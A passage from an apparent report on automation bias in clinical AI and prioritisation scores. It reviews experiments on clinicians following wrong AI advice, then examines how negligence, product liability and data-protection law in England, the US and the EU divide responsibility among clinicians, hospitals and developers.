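Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These mammograms may also have been somewhat harder to read than the others, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept a grade that was too high. In a clinic, that could lead to extra tests for healthy women, taking up appointments that other patients were waiting for.

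Audits found faults in prioritisation scores that affected whole groups of patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond to a model with this kind of fault. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients struggling to breathe, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

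The loss from a biased model was about four times the gain from an ordinary one. If a model behaved like the biased one for more than about a fifth of patients and like the ordinary one for the rest, these clinicians would on average do better without it. A hospital that knows only a model's average accuracy can't tell whether that share is above or below a fifth.

More recent experiments use large language models such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted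 in them. The second group scored significantly lower. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but 20 hours of training was evidently not enough to protect them from the errors.

A trial of lung pathology software is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings in which pathologists had AI assistance. The software was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the error. That is 0.2% of all readings, but a tenth of those where the software was wrong. A hospital deciding whether to use the software should care most about the 0.2%, along with the benefits. The one-in-ten rate better shows how well pathologists catch errors, and it matters more if the software makes more errors on new kinds of patients.

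### Explanations, citations and warnings

A common proposal is to have the software show what its output is based on, so that a doctor can spot bad reasoning. Jabbour's team tested this by showing about half the clinicians a heatmap, an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased by age, the heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This fall was 2.3 points smaller than in the group without explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to 7.2 points, which is still less than the accuracy lost without explanations.

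Sarah Jabbour suggested to Malcom and Smith that the heatmap may fail because a clinician has to work out what it means as well as whether it makes sense. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps also added little. The surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. Explanations in words may work better, since a doctor can compare each step with the patient's record.

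Citations seem to offer a more direct check, because the doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. Each doctor answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

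The table covers the decisions where either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Doctor right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Doctor's final answer right | 110 (64%) | 31 (65%) |
| Right when a citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Right when no citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

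Doctors were more likely to follow good advice, and much less likely to resist bad advice, when the citations seemed supportive. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways, and 23 cases is a small group. Still, it would be unfair to call these doctors careless, because in 15 cases they judged the evidence as the researchers had asked, found that it supported CORA, and gave up a correct answer. Reading a cited passage that appears to support a wrong answer can make a doctor more likely to accept that answer. The designers have more control over this risk than the doctor does, because they choose how the software finds and presents its sources.

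A warning about the particular case may be more useful than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been in standard tests and, for each case, saw a traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the suggestions.

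The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light also helps only if the other models detect errors that ChatGPT missed, and models with similar training might make some of the same mistakes. But the result matters for responsibility because the doctors in both groups had AI training and saw the same cases, while the display, which a vendor or hospital normally chooses, differed.

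Changing when the doctor sees the AI's opinion may matter less. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

### Good advice ignored

In the CORA experiment, doctors failed to take correct advice 61 times and abandoned a correct answer because of bad advice (over-reliance) 17 times. The two errors occurred at almost the same rate, in about 35% of the cases where each was possible. The counts differ because CORA was right more often than it was wrong, so doctors had many more chances to ignore good advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes the same two errors among doctors working on hormone disorders.

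An earlier trial may reflect the same problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on the same task by itself. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions or not known how to ask for them.

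Override rates are therefore easy to misread. In the 219 decisions in the table, doctors departed from CORA's answer 92 times, an override rate of 42%. They were right to do so 31 times and wrong 61 times. A manager who saw only the 42% might blame the software or praise the doctors' independence without knowing that two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes. If a score systematically underestimates need, most overrides might be right. A hospital can't learn much from the rate until it finds out what happened to the patients or asks a second clinician to review a sample.

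Restoring the override in Australian aged care would let assessors correct bad results, but they would probably make some good ones worse. The case for restoring it depends on how the errors they correct compare in number and seriousness with the errors they introduce, and on whether someone reviews those errors.

### When most alerts are false

Doctors also have good reason to ignore some scores. In the Michigan study of the Epic sepsis model, only about one in 38 flagged hospital stays involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. If assessing each flagged patient takes ten minutes, doctors would spend more than six hours for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up. That could still be well worth the time for a patient who might otherwise die.

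But no single doctor experiences it as six hours well spent, because each gets a long run of alerts that change nothing. After enough of them, it is natural to stop looking closely, which is known as alert fatigue. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed a family doctor who described alarms that "I just quickly click through to get them out of my face". One remark can't show how common this is, but it describes a predictable response to an alert that is usually wrong.

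A lower threshold can make this worse. In the invented clinic, it doubled the number of flagged patients and caught five more urgent ones. If staff skim the longer list, they could easily miss more than five urgent patients and lose the whole benefit.

A doctor in Stroud's study, discussing a tool that predicts suicide risk, pointed out that an alert advising clinicians to send a patient to a counsellor is useless if no counsellor is available.

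### Chest X-rays in a faster queue

LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial in five NHS trusts in England, tested whether a score gets patients with suspected lung cancer treated sooner, which written cases can't show. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues studied software that flags abnormal chest X-rays requested in primary care so that radiologists can read them first. Patients entered the trial between July 2023 and December 2024, according to *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports totals of 93,326 X-rays and 558 lung cancers, or about one cancer in every 167 X-rays.

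| Median time from X-ray | Without AI prioritisation | With AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

The reporting times come from University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* and the CT times from ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). Patients waited longer for a CT than for a diagnosis, presumably because the CT figure includes many people who turned out not to have cancer. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could have been due to chance. The two groups also started treatment at similar times and had cancers at similar stages.

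The software probably made so little difference because, without it, the report took only about two days of a 46-day wait. Most of the delay came later, while patients waited for scans and clinic appointments. The NHS aims for patients with a suspicious X-ray to have a CT within 72 hours, and faster reports did not bring the hospitals much closer to that target. Woznitza and colleagues advised against using the software to reorder X-rays in this setting. A radiologist who read every flagged X-ray immediately could not have made up for a shortage of CT appointments, and the people who decide how many scanners and staff a hospital has could have done more to shorten the wait.

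As in the invented clinic, patients whom the software does not flag may wait longer, even if the median wait falls. Suppose X-rays arrive on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a radiologist reports one each on Thursday, Friday and Saturday. If the radiologist reports them in order of arrival, each patient waits three days. If the software flags Tuesday's and Wednesday's X-rays and the radiologist reports those first, those two patients wait two days each and Monday's patient waits five. The median wait falls from three days to two and the average stays at three, but the unflagged patient waits two days longer. If that patient has a cancer that the software missed, the median improves despite the most serious delay of the week. To find such delays, a hospital would have to measure waiting times separately for unflagged patients who later turn out to have cancer.

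ReachMD also reports that the AI and the radiologists often disagreed about an X-ray. The radiologist could write a report that contradicted the software, which helped safeguard the diagnosis. But if the software had not flagged the X-ray, it had already waited in the queue by the time the radiologist read it, and disagreeing then could not undo the delay.

### What clinicians expect to be blamed for

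Dratsch has suggested that people rely less on automation if they feel accountable for their decisions, according to *AI bias may impair accuracy*, from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his experiment. If he is right, that is a practical argument for holding clinicians responsible, though interviews suggest that many already expect to be blamed.

Shared CAIRE, a British research project, ran mock consultations in which NHS clinicians met actors playing patients and had to decide whether to start insulin or whether to recommend a caesarean (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*). The team compared six arrangements, ranging from no AI to a chatbot that agreed a decision with the patient and left the clinician to approve or reject it. Each clinician tried three of the six. The researchers had written the prototype AI's outputs in advance, and some of its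 recommendations conflicted with clinical guidance.

Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable if something went wrong. One doctor asked, "Am I going to put my GMC registration on the line", meaning the licence to practise. Clinicians generally preferred an AI that gave them relevant information, such as the risk of uterine rupture, without recommending what to do. They worried that a recommendation didn't take the patient's wishes into account, and several wanted to know where its figures came from. The white paper concludes that AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations until the UK has reformed its product liability law.

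That advice is harder to apply to a prioritisation score, because a place in a queue is already a recommendation about who should go first, whereas a risk figure can be just information. The white paper recognises part of this problem. It warns that a hospital can turn an information tool into a recommending one by linking its output to a fixed protocol. For example, a sepsis score is no longer just information once crossing a threshold triggers an instruction to consider treatment.

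The project has limits. It relied on individual interviews with a small number of clinicians, and the MPS Foundation, which supports research into the risks clinicians face, paid for it. The white paper also cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible when an AI-assisted decision went wrong. Clinicians who are unsure of the rules may still assume, when interviewed, that they will be blamed.

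Stroud's interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in the American Midwest in early 2022 produced more varied answers. The doctors disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a faulty recommendation. One psychiatrist said that if a doctor simply trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the doctor's fault. A family doctor worried about disagreeing with a tool. If it flagged a patient as suicidal but the doctor talked to the patient and decided the danger was not immediate, the flag would still be in the record, and the doctor wondered whether it would count against them if the patient then died.

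Fear of blame for trusting a machine encourages a doctor to check, as Dratsch hopes, but fear of blame for overriding it encourages a doctor to follow it even against their own judgement. Making doctors feel more accountable could therefore increase over-reliance if they think overriding the score is harder to defend than following it. The hospital can reduce that risk by stating in advance that staff need not defer to the score, and by asking for reasons when they follow it in doubtful cases as well as when they override it.

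### Time to check

Experiments with radiologists, hospital doctors and trained users of ChatGPT mean a hospital can now foresee that some doctors will follow wrong scores, though it can't predict which doctors or which scores. A manager who plans as though clinicians will catch every error is ignoring published evidence, much like a manager who never asked for the invented clinic's sensitivity.

Clinicians have the training and the duty to check a score, which is some reason to hold them partly responsible for following a wrong one. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had the patient's symptoms, examination, blood results and X-ray, and could have rejected the biased prediction. In the pathology trial, the pathologist did not adopt a harmful error in response to nine in ten wrong outputs. If a doctor has time to look, sees clear evidence against a score, and follows it anyway, automation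 bias doesn't entirely excuse the decision.

But checking takes time, and the experiments left out the other work that fills a doctor's day. The registration of the 2025 ChatGPT trial, on the trial database MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives to work quickly as conditions that can make automation bias worse. Hospitals control these through staffing, rotas and targets. In a later trial by Goh's group, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, doctors using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A hospital that introduces AI and shortens appointments at the same time can't assume it will get the same benefit.

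In the invented clinic, a doctor would need 83 hours to read all 1,000 referrals for five minutes each. Reading only the 135 flagged ones would take about 11 hours, but then nobody would check the people most likely to suffer from the score's mistakes. To find all ten urgent patients the score missed, the doctor would have to read the other 865 referrals, which would take another 72 hours, and the clinic presumably bought the score to avoid that work. Reading a random 100 of the unflagged referrals would take just over eight hours and find, on average, about one of the ten.

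A hospital could test its own staff before relying on them to catch errors. It could plant a few known mistakes among old cases, ask clinicians to work through the cases at their usual pace, and count how many mistakes they catch. If they catch only four in ten, managers can allow more time, change the display or decide not to use the score.

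## How law and ethics divide responsibility

If a hospital finds that its clinicians catch only four in ten of a score's errors, someone still has to answer for the other six. There are three well-known theories of why that person is hard to identify. According to one, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, while the other two suggest that people tend to hold the wrong person responsible, usually whoever was closest to the patient.

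### Nobody, or the wrong person

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, but not if the brakes fail without warning, because the operator had no control over that. Matthias argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns can't, even in principle, predict what it will do, so they lack the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible. He concluded that since society won't give such machines up, it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

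*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having limited control over it. She assumes that control is spread across many people and machines, but that observers still look for one human near the accident. Her theory is mainly about how people assign blame, and experiments can test it.

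The liability sink is the legal counterpart, and it depends on clinicians being easier to sue than software companies. NHS guidance leaves the final decision with a clinician, who can't inspect the model's reasoning. A patient who sues the software company needs expensive experts to find and prove a defect in an opaque product. Suing the clinician takes less evidence, and the employer can pay. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a driver in one of the many Tesla collisions where Autopilot handed back control less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to react but would probably still be liable in the UK. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, also expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent.

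These theories fit together less well than they appear to. If a clinician takes the blame for something that someone else is responsible for, there is no responsibility gap.

### People chose the target

People chose what each score in this report predicts, where its threshold lies and who may override it. Many of the scores also don't learn while in use. The kidney equation and the Australian funding rules are fixed, and the UK liver score changes only when NHS Blood and Transplant changes it. Matthias's argument doesn't apply to these scores, because their designers could have worked out the result for any patient in advance.

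It applies better to a model such as Epic's, which developers trained on thousands of records. Nobody can predict which patient with sepsis the model will miss next, but a hospital can test it before switching it on and count how many it misses, as the manager of the invented clinic could have done. We routinely hold people responsible for risks of this kind. For example, a water company that skips its tests can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which customers would fall ill.

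English courts similarly ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if the exact way it came about was a surprise (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). A missed diagnosis is a foreseeable kind of harm from a diagnostic model, but a wholly new type of failure that gave no earlier sign may not be.

Matthias has since put more weight on power. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This problem differs from the one in his 2004 argument because it assumes that we can identify who is responsible but have trouble making them answer.

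Some gaps in responsibility may remain. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. The distinction helps with Sarah Meredith's case, where the agency that designed the liver score was known but her own doctors couldn't explain the score to her. A patient can also be harmed when the designer, the hospital and the doctor all acted reasonably. Nobody then deserves blame, and under fault-based law nobody has to pay. Berz points out that whether this is a gap depends on when we think patients should be compensated.

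### What courts expect of a clinician

Negligence law compares a clinician's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. In England the main test comes from *Bolam* (1957), which held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. The patient in that case was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or restraint. Medical opinion at the time was divided on both precautions, and the doctors won. *Bolitho* (1997), which concerned a child who died after a doctor did not attend to intubate him, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a judge can reject a common practice that makes no sense.

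In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published its view of how existing law applies to AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement doesn't bind any court, but judges may well follow it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of what the statement means for clinical negligence, concludes that the *Bolam* test remains central. A clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. A radiologist who declines without a logical reason to use an AI system that is good at finding tumours might also be found negligent.

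American courts also start from what competent doctors do. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen built on this by sorting cases into eight combinations, according to whether the software's advice matched the standard of care, whether it was correct, and whether the doctor followed it. Suppose a doctor uses an advisory score to decide whether a patient with a cough should see a specialist urgently or wait three months, and the patient has cancer. The doctor sends the patient urgently in four of the combinations, so the question of liability for delay arises only in the four where the patient waits.

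| Accepted practice for these symptoms | Score's advice | What the doctor does | Is the doctor liable for the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer urgently | Refer urgently | Rejects the advice | Probably |
| Refer urgently | Defer | Follows the advice | Probably |
| Defer | Defer | Follows the advice | Probably not |
| Defer | Refer urgently | Rejects the advice | Probably not |

A doctor's liability depends on accepted practice, not on the score. A doctor who defers a patient whom most colleagues would refer urgently could be found negligent even if the score recommended deferral, so the liability sink is a real danger here. If most colleagues would also defer the patient, the doctor is fairly safe, even after rejecting a correct warning. National guidelines backed the kidney equation, so it belongs in the third row, and a patient would struggle to show that a doctor who used it was negligent.

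Two of these answers could change if following a particular score becomes accepted practice. The doctor in the second row would gain a defence, and the doctor in the last row may lose one. Berz proposes three conditions for this change in England. The tool must be lawful to use, a body such as NICE, which issues national clinical guidance, must have endorsed it, and the clinician must be able to understand in clinical terms why it gave a particular result. A doctor who then departs from the result would need a reason beyond unease, such as evidence that the tool performs badly for similar patients.

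Berz is stricter about tools that mainly speed up work. She argues that relying on software to sort a radiology queue is riskier than relying on it to improve a diagnosis, and that the clinician remains responsible for what the sorting misses. That responsibility is reasonable for an X-ray the radiologist has open on the screen, but much less so for one still in the queue, which the radiologist has had no chance to look at.

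The main limit of the grid is its assumption that a doctor receives advice about a patient and can reject it. The doctor in the invented clinic received no advice about the ten urgent patients whom the score missed, and an Australian assessment delegate can't reject the result at all. For these patients, a claim can't rest only on the conduct of the person who signed.

### Proving that the delay did the harm

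A patient who proves negligence must also prove that it probably caused the harm, which is often harder after a deferral. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly reassured a man about a lump that turned out to be cancer, and treatment started about nine months late. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost in the UK's highest court because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. If a score delayed care for hundreds of patients like him, each could lose 17 percentage points of survival chance and none could recover damages on this basis.

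Thresholds raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a court decides that the invented clinic should have used the lower threshold, which would have caught five of the ten urgent patients it missed. If the clinic kept no scores, each of the ten can show only a 50% chance of being one of those five. A claimant needs more than 50%, so all ten could fail even though the clinic's mistake delayed five of them. Keeping the scores would allow an expert to apply the lower threshold and identify the five.

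Courts can stop a defendant from benefiting from missing records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise on its ships, so the Court of Appeal judged a deafened worker's evidence generously. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the taskforce suggests courts could do the same when a developer should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional should have noted a decision about whether an output was reliable. Berz adds that there must have been a duty to keep the missing record. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the judge refused to draw a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had been obliged to preserve it.

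The taskforce also thinks the opacity of AI might lead courts to relax the test of causation itself, as the House of Lords did in *Fairchild*. In that case, workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had made them ill, and the Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Berz is more doubtful, noting that the Supreme Court has since described *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. Her caution is easier to defend for most scores, because a hospital with good records can re-run a score, which isn't possible with an exposure to asbestos.

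### The hospital's own duty

Vicarious liability depends on finding an employee at fault. The taskforce's statement offers patients another route, based on an NHS trust's non-delegable duty to its patients, which Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) identifies as an addition to the earlier draft. Under this duty, a trust can give a task to somebody else but stays legally responsible for whether it is done with reasonable care. If a trust buys a diagnostic tool and a patient is harmed by a defect that is the developer's fault, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can pay the patient and then claim a contribution from the developer.

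This would relieve much of the pressure on clinicians, since a patient could win without proving that any clinician was careless. But somebody in the chain must still have failed to take reasonable care, so the patient may get no compensation if the developer did everything a reasonable developer would do.

The duty also has limits. In a case about treatment in 2008, Judge Melissa Clarke held that a primary care trust, a body that arranged local NHS services, did not owe patients this duty when an outside provider treated them negligently. A body that commissions care may therefore not owe a duty that the hospital providing it would. This matters for queues because commissioners can influence how many appointments a service offers.

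A trust can also be negligent in its own right, for example by failing to train staff. By the same reasoning, it could be negligent if it chose a threshold without asking how many urgent patients it would miss, or set a rota that left staff no time to check the scores. English courts have yet to rule on such a claim about a score.

American patients can sue a hospital for its employees' negligence, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which complicates these claims. Patients could also argue that the hospital chose or monitored the software carelessly. Courts have so far said little about this argument.

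The 2024 civil-rights rule on discriminatory tools gives American hospitals that receive federal money a clearer duty. It covers tools from paper formulas to machine-learning models, and requires hospitals to look for those that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. The kidney equation is one example. A hospital that looked only for race among the inputs would have missed the bias in the cost score. The rule's general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but the hospital would have to compare scores with patients' health to find the bias.

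### Suing the designer

In Great Britain, a patient harmed by a faulty hip implant can sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving carelessness. A faulty score probably doesn't give a patient the same right, because the Act covers goods, and Mills & Reeve reports the taskforce's view that software supplied on its own or as a service is unlikely to count. Clyde & Co says that software built into a scanner might count. A patient's rights would then depend on whether the same code arrived inside a machine, and it is hard to see why they should.

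A patient can still sue a developer for negligence. Mandagere describes the taskforce's example of a developer whose software reads scans. The developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The experiments on automation bias make it harder for developers to say they did not know of this risk. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's broader view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

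The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. Member states have until that date to pass their own laws, which can differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer may defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a policy paper from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, summarises the main changes. Manufacturers can be liable for unsafe updates and for what a product learns after sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided that it is at least probable. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern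 Ireland too, which would give patients there rights that patients elsewhere in the UK lack.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports a complaint from Medical Protection that AI suppliers sometimes use contract clauses to limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use such a clause to reduce what it owes an injured patient.

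The directive will work better for some faults than for others. The Arkansas software that mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy did not work as its designers intended, and if it had been sold in Europe under the new rules, a court could readily have found it defective. The UK liver score mostly works as intended, so a patient would have to argue that its five-year horizon makes it less safe than the public is entitled to expect, even though the dispute is about which patients the score should favour. A threshold that a hospital chose is even less likely to count as the manufacturer's defect, unless the manufacturer recommended it.

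American patients face different obstacles. Courts have often hesitated to treat medical software as a product, partly because a doctor makes the final decision. Federal approval can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims about the safety of a device approved through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) strictest review. Most AI devices have gone through a lighter review, based on similarity to an existing device, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker reviewed that way. The developer of a score that the FDA never reviewed has no such protection, but can still argue that it sold advice and not a product.

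### What insurers may leave to an algorithm

An insurer that uses a score also decides how the result affects the patient's coverage. Medicare Advantage plans have a duty to consider the individual patient, and in 2024 the agency that runs Medicare explained how that duty applies to forecasts like those of nH Predict. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but the prediction alone can't justify ending coverage. The plan must first establish that the patient no longer qualifies.

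California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar limits to state-regulated insurers. An AI tool must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and can't rely only on data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Including delay is useful because a postponed decision can harm a patient who is never refused care. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage plans and many employers' self-funded plans, so Californians may have different protection depending on their plan.

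An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law addresses whether a signature alone is enough, which the *Lokken* case has left open. A regulator would still need evidence that doctors followed these requirements.

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for the score. An insurer could comply with all of them and still use an inaccurate score, as long as a doctor properly considered each patient. The rules therefore rely heavily on the doctor's review, which the experiments suggest will sometimes fail.

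### Scores outside the device rules

Regulators could catch some bad scores before any patient is harmed, but in the United States many scores never reach the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative software, and the statute's examples include deciding eligibility for benefits and analysing past claims to predict the use of services. The cost score in Obermeyer's study closely resembles the second example, so a regulator could treat it as administrative software even though it helped decide which patients got a nurse's attention.

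Another exclusion covers software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse images or signals, and it must let clinicians review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. A program that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device, while one that ranks referrals from data in the patient's record may not be.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Until then, it had treated software that produced a single recommendation as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician in an emergency may not have time to review the recommendation, so a sepsis alert is still less likely to qualify than a score for routine referrals.

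The exclusion rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will do so, and will notice what is wrong with it. Experiments such as Jabbour's put that assumption in doubt.

The EU's AI Act instead lists uses that count as high-risk, including triage of patients in emergency care, assessment of eligibility for public healthcare services, and pricing of health insurance. Software that is a medical device also counts if an outside body must assess it before sale. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. Organisations that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Australia's binding assessment would have been hard to defend under these rules.

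However, it might not have come under them, because the Act doesn't cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, which describes the Australian algorithms quite well. Software that ranks people waiting for a hip replacement can affect who waits a year, but it could also fall outside the Act's categories unless it is a medical device. The ranking isn't emergency triage, and everyone on the list is already eligible.

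The high-risk duties that would protect patients were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for medical devices. Once they apply, organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be shorter than the delay in a patient's care. If a patient's cancer goes unnoticed for a year, the hospital could already have lawfully deleted the logs needed to show how the score affected their care.

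### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many scores, including simple ones. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation can try to avoid this rule by having a person sign off on the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for those who produce a score to leave responsibility with those who act on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then refused. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA disclosed only the broad outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case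 had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no way to get a full explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made and the agency would have had no duty to.

The same reasoning fits some medical scores. If an outside company scores requests for treatment and a doctor refuses nearly every request with a low score, the company has arguably made the decision, even if the doctor signed the refusal. Because the company uses health data, its automated decision would generally be lawful only with the patient's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the patient's rights. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that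 providing a formula isn't enough.

How far the ruling applies to a clinician's decision depends on how the clinician uses the score. A doctor who examines the patient and sometimes departs from the score isn't drawing strongly on it in the way the lender did. Frequent agreement alone wouldn't prove that a doctor was drawing strongly on the score, because a good score and a good doctor should usually agree. It would be stronger evidence if doctors kept agreeing with the score when it was wrong, as radiologists often did in Dratsch's experiment. A hospital that found a similar pattern in its own queue would struggle to argue that its doctors were making the decisions.

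The argument is strongest for patients whom a score doesn't flag. After a sepsis alert, a doctor assesses the flagged patient and decides what to do, but when an unflagged patient waits in a long queue, the software has set the wait and no person has considered the case. Whether a longer wait is serious enough to count will depend on the illness, and the court hasn't decided a case like this.

The SCHUFA ruling wouldn't shift responsibility to the vendor when a hospital runs the vendor's model on its own computers, as many do. SCHUFA calculated its score itself, whereas such a hospital both produces and uses the score. The ruling also doesn't bind British courts. Parliament changed the UK's version of the rule in 2025, and the test is now whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The liver score could raise a question under that test, since no person decides that the patient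 in fortieth place should stay there.

### Should clinicians carry less of the liability?

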